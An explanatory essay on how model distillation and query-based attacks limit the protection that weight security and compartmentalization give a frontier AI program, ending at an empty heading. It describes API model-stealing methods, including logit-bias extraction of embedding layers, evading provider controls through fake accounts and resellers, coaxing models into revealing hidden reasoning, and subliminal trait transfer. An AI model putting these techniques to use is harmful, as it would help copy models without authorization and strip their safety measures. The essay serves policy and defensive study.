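# Model distillation as a limit on compartmentalizing frontier AI

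## Why guarding a model's weights may not guard what it can do

Model distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anyone who can query someone else's model can try to distill it too, which makes it harder to keep an advanced model secret while letting the public use it.

Suppose a government funds a program to build a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best systems of its day. It splits the work among companies, laboratories and universities, known as performers. One performer assembles the training data, another writes the training software, another operates the computers, and none of them sees enough to rebuild the whole. Guards and encryption protect the finished model in a few data centers. Then the program opens the model to thousands of users in hospitals, engineering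 firms and universities. They have no direct access to its weights, but they can send it questions, and a user can save every answer to train another model.

The guarded file holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage. Anyone who has the weights and the computing power can run the model without permission. The users in the example have only query access, which means they can send prompts and read answers through an app or an API (a programming interface that lets software send the prompts), but they never see the weights.

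*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper for policymakers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the stages of training that produce those weights. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection that includes much of the public internet. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate chosen example answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. In distillation, which can happen at any of these stages, one model (the student) trains on answers supplied by another (the teacher).

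Distillation once had a narrower meaning. In 2015 Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described a method in which a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible output. *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture from the RLHF Book, distinguishes this technical sense from today's looser one, in which a weaker model trains on a stronger one's outputs. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 post in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, noted that APIs do not expose the information the narrower method needs. People who copy a model through an API therefore use the text of its answers.

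### What weight security and compartments are for

Weight security is meant to stop anyone from stealing the file that contains a model's weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, RAND (2024) explained that this file deserves more protection than a lab's other assets because it embodies all the expensive computing, data and algorithmic work that went into the model. RAND cites a cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, from Stanford University's AI Index report for 2024. A thief pays only to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets, because the file is so large that copying it is easier to notice, and most people who work with a model never need to read its weights in full.

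Methods are harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND framework from weights to techniques and design know-how. This knowledge is in code, documents and people's memories, and it can leak through a conversation or a screen that a visitor sees. It is also valuable, since better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The paper's main recommendation is compartmentalization, which means dividing work, knowledge and files so that no person or organization has more than their task requires. The division gets stricter at each higher level of protection.

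Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, asked for both kinds of protection in 2024. The chapter *lock down the labs* in *Situational Awareness*, his essay on the race to advanced AI, called for data centers cut off from outside networks, rigid siloing of information, and researchers working in the sealed rooms that US agencies use for classified material. He guessed that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the implementation details of a given breakthrough. In another chapter, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2027 or 2028. Also in 2024, a congressional commission on China urged a "Manhattan Project-like program", as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warned that components from existing supply chains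 could bring hostile hardware into such a project's data centers.

Most of these proposals are for a single closed project. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes a facility whose servers have no connection to the outside world. If nobody outside can query the model, distillation by outsiders is hardly a concern. An article in Lawfare instead proposed an Apollo-style national program whose first listed objective is to spread AI through American society. The program in the example tries to do both, with Manhattan Project-style security for the weights and broad access to the model's answers.

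### Four ways to lose a model's secrets

People speak of "stealing a model" when they mean any of four quite different events.

The most direct way to take a model's capabilities is to steal its weights. The thief then has the model itself, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND listed 38 ways an attacker could do this, in nine categories, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to bribery to an armed break-in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the weights also reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

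A user who can only query a model can still try to reconstruct its weights. Every answer depends on the weights, so in theory enough answers would determine them. Researchers have used ordinary API access to recover the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models. These matrices are tables of numbers that link tokens to a model's internal calculations. Recovering the rest of the weights may be much harder. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about such extraction, with some calling it very easy and others obviously infeasible. RAND left open whether a fraction of the weights would be useful to a thief.

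Distillation avoids that problem. The copier trains a student model to produce answers similar to the teacher's, without needing the teacher's weights, and the student may have a different size and design. This requires a model to start from and computing power for the training, so it takes much more work than running a stolen file. The student also tends to resemble the teacher most closely on the kinds of questions the copier asked. RAND listed distillation alongside extraction as a threat to weights but excluded the misuse of legitimate APIs from its study.

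Finally, a rival can learn a method from a paper, a former employee or a stolen document, but it still has to find the data and pay for the training run. Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness cites an American indictment over AI code from Google. According to the prosecutors, a Google employee pasted source files into a notes application, saved them as PDFs and uploaded them to a private account, and nobody noticed at the time.

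Locked data centers protect against theft of the weights, and dividing knowledge limits how much any one person can leak. Neither prevents distillation, because the copier uses only the outputs that the model gives every customer. According to CNAS, American companies have invested heavily in securing their weights, but distillation gets past those defenses because it doesn't require the weights.

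### The argument and its disputed steps

The worry can be set out as an argument with four premises.

1. Compartments and locked data centers protect a model's weights and the recipe for making it.
2. Serving the model hands out question-and-answer pairs to everyone with query access.
3. Training a student on such pairs transfers much of the teacher's ability, at a small share of the teacher's cost.
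4. A program that serves its model broadly cannot keep determined copiers from collecting the pairs they need.

If all four hold, compartments protect less of what the model can do than they seem to.

The first premise assumes the best case for the program, in which the weights stay secure. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* summarizes RAND as finding that keeping weights from a determined state may be impossible without government help. Even if that help comes and the weights stay secure, the rest of the argument is unaffected, because it doesn't involve stealing them. Premise 2 nearly describes what it means to serve a model, though a provider has some control over what the answers contain. Many providers hide the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, or show only a summary.

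The disputed premises are 3 and 4.

CNAS argues that distillation can pass a lot of ability to the student model. In its view, a developer who trains on a better model's outputs can make larger gains at each step than one who works alone, and better results at one stage of training improve the next. CNAS also points out that several firms have gone to great trouble to collect American models' answers, which it thinks would be a strange mistake if they gained little. This is some evidence, but it fits a small benefit nearly as well as a large one, since collecting answers costs little compared with a training run. CNAS concedes that measuring the effect directly would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and that outsiders have none of what they would need to do this.

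Lambert is more doubtful. He described the benefits in Interconnects as very "jagged", large for a developer with no training pipeline of its own in some area and slight elsewhere. His main technical reason is that in reinforcement learning a model has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's attempts cannot replace them. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he also argued that distillation is losing importance as reinforcement learning contributes more to a model's final performance. He thinks distilled examples can start a model on a new skill, but that a long process of filtering and further training follows. Lambert builds such models himself, which gives his account some weight, but it is a practitioner's judgment without a controlled comparison. Even the White House makes a weaker claim than premise 3. Its April 2026 memorandum on the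 subject, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), held that copiers do not replicate the full capabilities of American models but do produce similar models to sell for less.

Lambert wrote in Interconnects that fully restricting distillation "seems almost impossible" when access is so widely distributed. A copier can spread queries over many accounts and several cloud companies, or go through a proxy reseller, a service that passes on other people's queries and hides who sent them. CNAS agrees that present defenses are insufficient and that no single company sees enough to stop a careful campaign. But it recommends shared warning signals between companies, sanctions on resellers and new export-control powers. These measures aim to make copying slower and more expensive, and they would make little sense if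 copiers were unstoppable.

So the writers who are surest that distillation transfers a lot of capability also think something can be done about access, while the best-known sceptic about transfer thinks the access problem is close to insoluble. The argument works only if students learn a lot from the teacher and the program cannot keep copiers out. Both conditions are matters of degree. A student with two thirds of the teacher's programming skill and almost none of its skill at long research projects might be a disaster for a program worried about cyberattacks but tolerable for one that mainly wants to stay ahead in research.

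Premise 4 is conditional too, since it covers only models that a program serves broadly. A developer that considered distillation an extreme risk could withdraw its API and offer the model only inside its own products. Lambert raises this possibility but doubts that any leading company will choose it soon, because the API is such a basic part of the business. A government program does not depend on API revenue, so it has more choices about access than a company does.

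### The quarrel over names

Around the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer of training on OpenAI's outputs. Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies in February 2026, calling the practice "distillation attacks". Lambert objected to that term in May, in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. He argued that the companies were wrong to evade the provider's controls, fake identities and trick models into revealing reasoning that the provider meant to hide, which he would call "jailbreaking or abuse". But training on another model's outputs, he wrote, is standard practice. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), and his own institute's Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed ones. Elon Musk eventually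 answered "Partly" when OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

Lambert fears that a law aimed at "distillation" could reach a good deal of academic and small-company work, and perhaps the Chinese open-weight models on which much of that work depends. Providers' terms generally forbid customers to build competing models from the answers they receive, but the companies have mostly not enforced this, which has allowed the work to grow. It is also unclear what counts as distillation. Lambert describes a developer who uses a GPT model to make some training data for a small document-reading model, runs that small model over a mass of documents, and trains a third model on the result. It is hard to say whether this developer has distilled GPT.

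CNAS keeps the term but narrows it, defining "adversarial distillation" as extracting a model's capabilities at scale, through unauthorized access to American AI systems, to develop models for a foreign adversary or entities under its jurisdiction. Unauthorized access includes using false credentials and getting around technical, contractual, identity or geographic controls. This definition already accommodates much of Lambert's point, because it excludes developers distilling their own models and customers distilling with permission. It also excludes xAI, regardless of OpenAI's terms, because no foreign adversary is involved.

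Other terms for distillation reflect different concerns. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint safety body, stresses that a copy may acquire a model's capabilities without its safety measures. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, uses the term "model extraction attacks", which is confusing because RAND used "model extraction" to mean recovering weights through queries. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) questions the common assumption that distillation is theft.

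"Unauthorized distillation" is a more neutral term for distillation that breaks the provider's terms or access rules, whoever does it and for whatever purpose. Permission matters for contracts and sanctions but does not affect the training, because a student model learns the same things from an answer whether or not the provider allowed its use.

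## What a model's answers reveal to people who can only query it

A student model can learn only from what the teacher's answers contain. The same question might return a bare number, a worked solution, a summary of the model's reasoning, or a long log of an agent opening files and running programs, and the provider decides which of these its customers see. In experiments, students learn least from bare answers, more from summaries of reasoning and most from full reasoning traces. Experiments have not ranked token probabilities, records of tool use or grades, so these have to be ranked by the information they contain.

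### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (GPT-4's has about 100,000). The software then picks one token, which is all the reader sees. If a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", the full probabilities might be 95% for Canberra, 3% for Sydney and tiny amounts for thousands of other tokens. A student model trained to match these probabilities learns more than it would from the text alone, including how confident the teacher was and which wrong answers it gave the most probability. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's original distillation method used this information.

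Customers of commercial models don't get the model's score for every possible next token. When Carlini, Paleka and colleagues wrote *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they knew of no production model that returned these full scores. Some APIs returned the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. Reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer, can offer even less. In July 2025, Microsoft listed token probabilities among the features that OpenAI's reasoning models did not support on Azure.

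### Recovering parameters through queries

Token probabilities also matter because each one gives an equation in which the model's weights are the unknowns, so someone who collects enough probabilities can try to solve for the weights.

For simple models this works completely. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked models that Amazon and a company called BigML hosted for their customers, such as classifiers that recognize handwritten digits. One common type, logistic regression, multiplies each of its *d* inputs by a weight, adds the results together with a constant β, and turns the total into a probability *p*. Rearranging the formula gives

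$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + \beta$$

The attacker chooses the inputs *x* and reads *p* from the answer, so each query supplies one linear equation. After *d* + 1 queries there are as many equations as unknowns, and the attacker can solve for the weights. The team copied a digit classifier on Amazon with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Copying decision trees, which classify an input by a series of branching questions, took between 1,150 and 4,013 queries on BigML, and every copy agreed with its original on all the inputs tested. The researchers had trained the originals themselves, in their own accounts, as stand-ins for a victim's models. Hiding the probability and returning only the predicted category raised the number of queries by up to 100 times, but the copies still matched their targets on more than 99% of possible inputs.

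Large language models are far harder targets. Carlini and colleagues were the first to extract exact internal values from one in commercial use, namely its embedding matrix, which is the model's last layer. For a prompt *p*, the layers before it produce a list of *h* numbers, g(*p*), and the last layer multiplies that list by a matrix **W** with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{scores}(p) = \mathbf{W} \cdot g(p)$$

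The attack works because the model's width, *h*, is much smaller than the vocabulary, so a list of 100,000 scores is a mixture of only *h* underlying numbers. If someone collects score lists for many random prompts, the first *h* lists are independent and every later one is a combination of them. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model the team used to check the method, the number of independent lists stopped rising at 2,048, the model's true width. A standard decomposition of the collected lists then gives **W**, except for an unknown mixing of its columns that cannot be determined from the outputs.

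The commercial APIs did not return full score lists, so the team rebuilt them using logit bias, a setting that lets a customer raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Raising the scores of obscure tokens brought them into the short list of visible probabilities, and the team then subtracted the known increase. In this way it recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found that the models were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide. OpenAI had given permission and confirmed the results. The team also worked out the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but agreed not to publish them, and estimated that recovering those models' last layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000 in queries.

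Before Carlini and colleagues published their paper, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers suggested several remedies, including refusing requests that use logit bias and ask for token probabilities together, since having both made the attack about ten times cheaper. They doubted providers could hide the scores completely, because other settings might leak them too.

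None of this came close to copying a model. The last layer is a small part of a model. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, which has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, it contains about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. The method also depends on the last layer being a plain matrix multiplication. The layers before it contain nonlinear steps, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to them. Earlier researchers had reconstructed entire neural networks from their outputs, but those networks were small and of a simple kind. Their methods also need inputs that an attacker can change by tiny amounts, which isn't possible with words.

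Carlini and colleagues distinguish model stealing that aims for fidelity, where the copy gives the same outputs as the original on every input, from model stealing that aims for accuracy, where the copy performs as well as the original on some kind of task. Their attack aimed for fidelity. They left open whether attacks like theirs would ever be more dangerous than distillation, which aims only for accuracy and needs only text.

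### Answers with and without the working

How much a model learns from a text depends largely on whether the text includes the steps that led to the answer. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Distillation Game* by training copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta with about 3 billion weights, on different kinds of material. They tested the copies on two sets of mathematics problems. GSM8K contains school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic, and MATH contains harder competition problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and other subjects.

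| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Reasoning text from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Reasoning text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Reasoning text from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |
| Full traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open-weight model | about 57% | 15.17% |

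On GSM8K, nearly all of the gain came from the reasoning text. One GSM8K problem describes an airplane with 12 rows of eight seats, where passengers may use only three quarters of the seats, and asks how many stay empty. A student model trained only on the answer, 24, must learn to produce it in one step, while a student trained on the reasoning learns to write down 96 seats, then 72 in use, then 24 empty, and each of those steps is easy even for a small model.

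The result on MATH was very different. Training on answers alone already brought the student to 11%, and adding the reasoning text raised its score by one to five points. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but there are some likely reasons. Some competition problems have short answers that a model can guess or reach in one step, which would help a student trained on answers alone. The others require theorems and techniques that a model this small may not learn from about 5,000 examples, however clear the teacher's solutions are. The problems are also harder for the teachers, and the open-weight teacher in the last row of the table solved 87% of GSM8K but only 62% of MATH. Its outputs also stopped at 1,024 tokens, which would have cut off some of the longest solutions.

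Worked steps can still matter for hard problems, despite the small gain on MATH. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) used a bigger student that was already competent, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained it on 10,000 answers from the larger Qwen3-14B. The student solved 67.8% of a 500-problem subset of MATH when the training answers included worked steps, and 31.4% when the steps were removed. A student that can follow the steps evidently learns a lot from them. But part of the gap may be damage from training on bare answers, which may teach a model to stop writing out steps it could already do.

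When Jiang removed the explanations from the programming answers and left only the code, the student did slightly better on a test of Python problems. A finished program already shows how it solves the problem, so an explanation adds little. The same may be true of contracts, translations and other writing in which the finished text shows the work behind it.

A model of this size can usually do some school arithmetic, so the untrained model's scores below 1% probably mean that it often failed to give its answer in the expected form. If so, part of the jump to over 50% came from learning how to lay out a solution, and the figures overstate how much mathematics the student learned from the teacher.

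Every provider shows customers the final answers they pay for, and an answer to a mathematics question usually includes an explanation. Jiang's teacher model ran with its separate reasoning mode switched off, so all the steps the student learned from were in the visible answer. A provider that hides the reasoning trace still shows steps like these.

### Summaries and full reasoning traces

A summary of a model's reasoning keeps the main line of argument but leaves out most of the exploration and checking in the full trace. In the traces that Allouah and colleagues reproduce, the model considers a shortcut, goes back to the long method, checks its multiplication and confirms the result a second way.

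Allouah and colleagues found that students learn less from summaries than from full traces, and generally less from bare answers than from summaries. The size of the gap between summaries and full traces is harder to judge, because they call the text from the three commercial models "traces" in one place and "summaries" in another. The text was probably summaries, since these providers seldom return full traces. If so, the student scored between 52% and 55% on GSM8K after training on the commercial models' summaries, and about 57% after training on full traces from the small open-weight model. The two did about equally well on MATH. The teachers also differed in ability, so these results don't isolate the effect of summarizing. Still, summaries from a strong model seem to teach a small student nearly as much mathematics as full traces from a weaker one. Full traces may have a bigger advantage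 for a stronger student on problems that require many false starts, which GSM8K does not test.

Commercial providers have become steadily less willing to show this text. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full reasoning in January 2026, but customers who wanted the same from the Claude 4 models had to ask their account team. By July 2026 Anthropic had set Claude 5 and later models to return no reasoning text by default, though customers could opt in to a summary. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* states that users of models such as o3 and o4-mini see only summaries of the reasoning, and gives safety as the reason. Providers also report attempts to extract the text they hide.

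Full traces are nevertheless easy to find, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can read everything it writes. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can display the complete reasoning of the open-weight gpt-oss models, and notes that the models OpenAI hosts will not offer this for the time being. A copier can therefore easily get full traces from good models, but seldom from the best ones.

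### Records of tool use, and grades

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. It might search a set of files, edit one, run a test, read the error message and try again. The record of such a session shows each action and its result. A student model could learn from it which action to take in a given situation and how to recover from a mistake, neither of which appears in a finished answer. Allouah and colleagues list tool-use sequences and error corrections among the outputs a copier could collect, though their experiments covered only mathematics. Such records probably belong near the top of the ranking for anyone who wants an agent. They contain many decisions per task and often show whether the task succeeded, so a copier can keep the successful sessions and discard the rest.

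The commands a model sends to tools are hard to hide. In most uses of an API, the customer's own computer runs the tools, so the provider has to send each command in a form that the computer can carry out. The provider can still hide the reasoning between commands. OpenAI lets a customer's software store that reasoning in encrypted form and send it back at the next step, so the model can continue its work without the customer reading it. A provider that runs the whole agent inside its own product can hide the commands too and show only the finished work.

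A user can also ask a model to grade work, either by picking the better of two solutions or by giving a score from 1 to 5. Each grade contains very little information, and a student model cannot learn from grades to do something it never manages even by chance. But the copier can let the student make its own attempts and use the teacher only to grade them, which partly gets around Lambert's objection about reinforcement learning.

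A good model's grades can be fairly reliable. Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score how easily a reader could check the reasoning in their traces, and compared 30 of its scores with a human rater's. The two differed by an average of 0.4 points on a five-point scale. This is easier than judging whether a research plan is sound, however, and they did not train a student model on the grades. A provider could not easily withhold such grades, because companies routinely use one model to check another's work, as Jiang and Allouah and colleagues both did in their research.

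### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can learn from the content of all these outputs. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described another route, subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits.

The researchers start with two copies of one model. They instruct the first copy, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as cats, and then ask it only to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and train the second copy, which never saw the instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the second copy in some cases names cats far more often than it did before the training.

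Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 10,000 number lists for each student and 5,000 test answers. Before training, the model mentioned a wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on number lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned one in up to 50.4% of answers with Qwen's default opening instruction, and in up to 97.9% with an instruction that called it ChatGPT.

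Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and the student started from the same base model, but not when they started from different ones. This is probably because a student that starts from the same weights the teacher started from also moves toward the teacher in other respects when it is trained to imitate the teacher's numbers.

A copier who distills a closed model usually can't meet this condition. Without the weights, the copier has to start from a different model and rely on what the answers contain. The exception would be if the developer had also released an open-weight model built from the same base. Even then, the experiments of this kind transferred preferences, such as a liking for wolves, which are very different from abilities such as writing software.

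Nief and colleagues also found the effect fragile. It depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The preference for cats passed best when the additional set was small, and the preference for eagles passed best when it was eight times larger. Neither passed when the researchers trained all the weights, and a preference for dolphins never passed at all. The effect also depended on the prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers was tested with the same opening instruction used in training, and the rate fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed that instruction from the test. Their title calls the effect an artifact, which may go too far, because Cloud and colleagues got their strongest and most consistent results by fine-tuning OpenAI's models through its API, and OpenAI does not disclose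 what method that service uses.

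## How another model is trained on those answers

Training on a teacher's answers changes the student's weights in many small steps, each of which makes the student a little more likely to produce the teacher's outputs. The original method of distillation trains the student on the teacher's token probabilities, and a later version needs only the text of the teacher's answers.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

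*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives an example of what a student can learn from the probabilities of wrong answers. A network that classifies images may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny probability of showing a garbage truck, but that is still many times the probability it gives to a carrot. A student that matches all the probabilities also learns which things resemble each other, information that the label "BMW" does not contain.

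Many of these probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by softening them. A model first computes a score for each possible output, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

For a language model, $z_i$ is the teacher's score for token $i$, the sum runs over every token $j$ in the vocabulary, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature narrows the gaps between the scores, which moves probability from the most likely token to the others.

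The same formula turns the student's own scores into its probabilities, $q_i(T)$. Training then minimizes a loss, a number that measures how far the student is from its target:

$$L = -T^2\sum_i p_i(T)\,\ln q_i(T)\;-\;\lambda \ln q_c(1)$$

The first term is smallest when the student's softened probabilities equal the teacher's. The second applies only when the correct answer, $c$, is known, and it shrinks as the student gives that answer a higher probability at the normal temperature. Its weight, λ, is small. Softening reduces the first term's effect on the student's weights by roughly a factor of $T^2$, and multiplying the term by $T^2$ offsets this. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

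Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the prompt is "The capital of Australia is". The scores below are invented, and the probabilities follow from the formula.

| Token | Teacher's score | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 2 | Student's score | Student at T = 1 | Student at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 93.6% | 73.6% | 2 | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| Sydney | 1 | 4.7% | 16.4% | 1 | 24.5% | 30.7% |
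| Melbourne | 0 | 1.7% | 10.0% | 0 | 9.0% | 18.6% |

Before multiplying by $T^2$, the sum in the first term is 0.49 at a temperature of 1 and 0.86 at a temperature of 2. Sydney and Melbourne contribute 22% of the sum at the lower temperature and 42% at the higher one, so raising the temperature makes the student's training depend much more on how the teacher ranks the wrong answers.

An experiment with handwritten digits shows how much a student can learn from these probabilities. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images they used to train a student. The student at first misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of these errors came from one number inside the student that made it answer "3" too rarely. When the researchers changed that number to the value that worked best on the test, the student misread only 14 threes. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the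 probability of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

### Matching only the text

Someone who queries a commercial model usually gets no $p_i$ to put into this formula. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out the version that needs none, although they were trying to shrink their own translation models. Ideally, they reasoned, a student should match the teacher's probabilities for whole texts:

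$$L = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\ln q(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ runs over every text the teacher could write in reply, and $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to that text. Nobody can compute this sum, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Kim and Rush replaced it with a single text, the highest-scoring translation that a search through the teacher's outputs could find. That leaves

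$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln q(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

where $y$ is now the teacher's one answer, $N$ is its length in tokens and $y_n$ is its *n*th token. Each term measures the student's surprise at the next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. The surprise is zero if the student gave that token a probability of 1, and it grows as the probability falls. In the example, if the teacher's text reads "Canberra", the loss is −ln 0.665, or 0.41. The teacher's ranking of Sydney above Melbourne no longer appears anywhere.

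Kim and Rush's student models learned more from the teacher's translations than from its word-by-word probabilities when translating English to German, and about as much when translating Thai to English. This was true even though the single translation they kept had on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability for German to English and 2.3% for Thai to English. Translation may be a favorable case, because acceptable translations of a sentence resemble each other far more than acceptable answers to an open question do.

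A customer can also estimate the probabilities from text alone. Sending the example prompt 1,000 times would produce about 936 answers of "Canberra", 47 of "Sydney" and 17 of "Melbourne", which is very close to the teacher's distribution. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from a company that sells a model-training service, explains that training on sampled text has the same objective as training on the full probabilities. Sampled text is less efficient, because repeating one prompt reveals the probabilities at only one position, while a long answer has thousands of positions and two sampled answers soon diverge into different wording. Withholding token probabilities therefore slows copying, but the student can still learn the teacher's distribution from its text.

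According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek made R1's smaller students by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models for two or three passes over about 800,000 text examples, although it owned R1 and could have used its token probabilities. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, instead describes this distillation as using token probabilities. If DeepSeek's account is right, its students show what text alone can transfer.

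### From prompts to a finished student

Minimizing $L_{\text{seq}}$ is one step in a longer process that begins with choosing prompts. Lambert writes in his post on how distillation is used today that fine-tuning sets have typically had about a million prompts, and that finding them is now often the hardest part, especially if the builder also wants tasks that a program can check during later reinforcement learning. The copier has to decide which abilities the student should have and choose prompts that cover them. A copier who asks only for short Python functions will get a student that writes short Python functions.

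The builder then collects the teacher's answers. The teacher helps most at this stage because it supplies complete examples of things the student cannot yet do. Lambert thinks that answers from reasoning models would be very hard to train on without the hidden reasoning. Experiments with small students suggest it is less difficult than that, because the students learned a good deal from the worked steps in visible answers, and probably from summaries too.

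The builder then filters the answers by running programs against tests, comparing mathematical results with known solutions, and removing duplicates and broken text. The teacher can also clean or grade the data at this stage. In Interconnects, Lambert describes most distillation as data processing of this kind, in which a model reads and rewrites a lot of existing material to produce a few good training tokens. Much of the teacher's contribution may therefore never appear as an answer in the final data set.

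The next step is fine-tuning on the filtered set. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation from text, describes the usual loss, which covers only the answer's tokens and not the prompt's. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calls the computing cost of this stage negligible for R1 and infers that a limited number of reasoning traces is enough to turn a base model into a competent reasoner.

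The results are hard to predict, though. Lambert reports that training on a particular teacher's outputs has sometimes made students worse, and that the best-known open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers. Often a smaller, less obvious model works better. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a similar pattern in pre-training. When the student's size and the budget are fixed, a better teacher helps up to a point, after which further improvements in the teacher can make the student worse. A program's most advanced model may therefore be a less useful source of training text than its abilities suggest.

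Once the student can solve some of the problems, the builder has it attempt each one many times, keeps the correct attempts and fine-tunes it on them, a method called rejection sampling. The student wrote these attempts, so they contain no steps beyond its ability. A teacher can help pick the good ones.

Reinforcement learning also trains the student on its own attempts, but it uses the failures as well. In the method DeepSeek used for R1, as Epoch AI describes it, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and a program or another model gives each answer a reward. The builder subtracts the group's average from each reward, then adjusts the weights to make above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. The stages can come in a different order. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which summarizes DeepSeek's account,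 the company began with more than 100,000 filtered reasoning samples from R1-Zero, an earlier DeepSeek model. It then ran large-scale reinforcement learning, built the set of about 800,000 examples by rejection sampling, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

Lambert points out that another model's attempts cannot replace the student's own. This is because the update changes how often the student does things it already does some of the time, and an answer it would almost never write gives little information about which of its habits to change. Errors can also compound. A teacher's solution shows how to continue from correct steps, but if the student makes a mistake in the third line of a proof, the teacher's examples may never have covered that situation, and the first mistake may lead to others. Song and Zheng cite a result from research on imitation that if the learner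 makes small errors even on the expert's own path, the total error can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the task's length. This matters most for agents and long research problems.

Epoch AI estimated that R1's first round of reinforcement learning used about 8,000 updates, each with 1,024 questions, 64 attempts per question and an average of 4,000 tokens per attempt. That makes about 2 trillion tokens, several hundred times as many as in the 800,000 examples used to train the student. The numbers of questions and attempts are guesses based on DeepSeek's earlier work, and Epoch AI warns that the total could be half as large.

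DeepSeek reported, however, that its small distilled models outperformed the small models it trained directly with reinforcement learning, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Lambert's argument that distillation is becoming less important is therefore strongest for models near the frontier, whose builders can afford trillions of tokens of practice.

### Having the teacher score the student's own text

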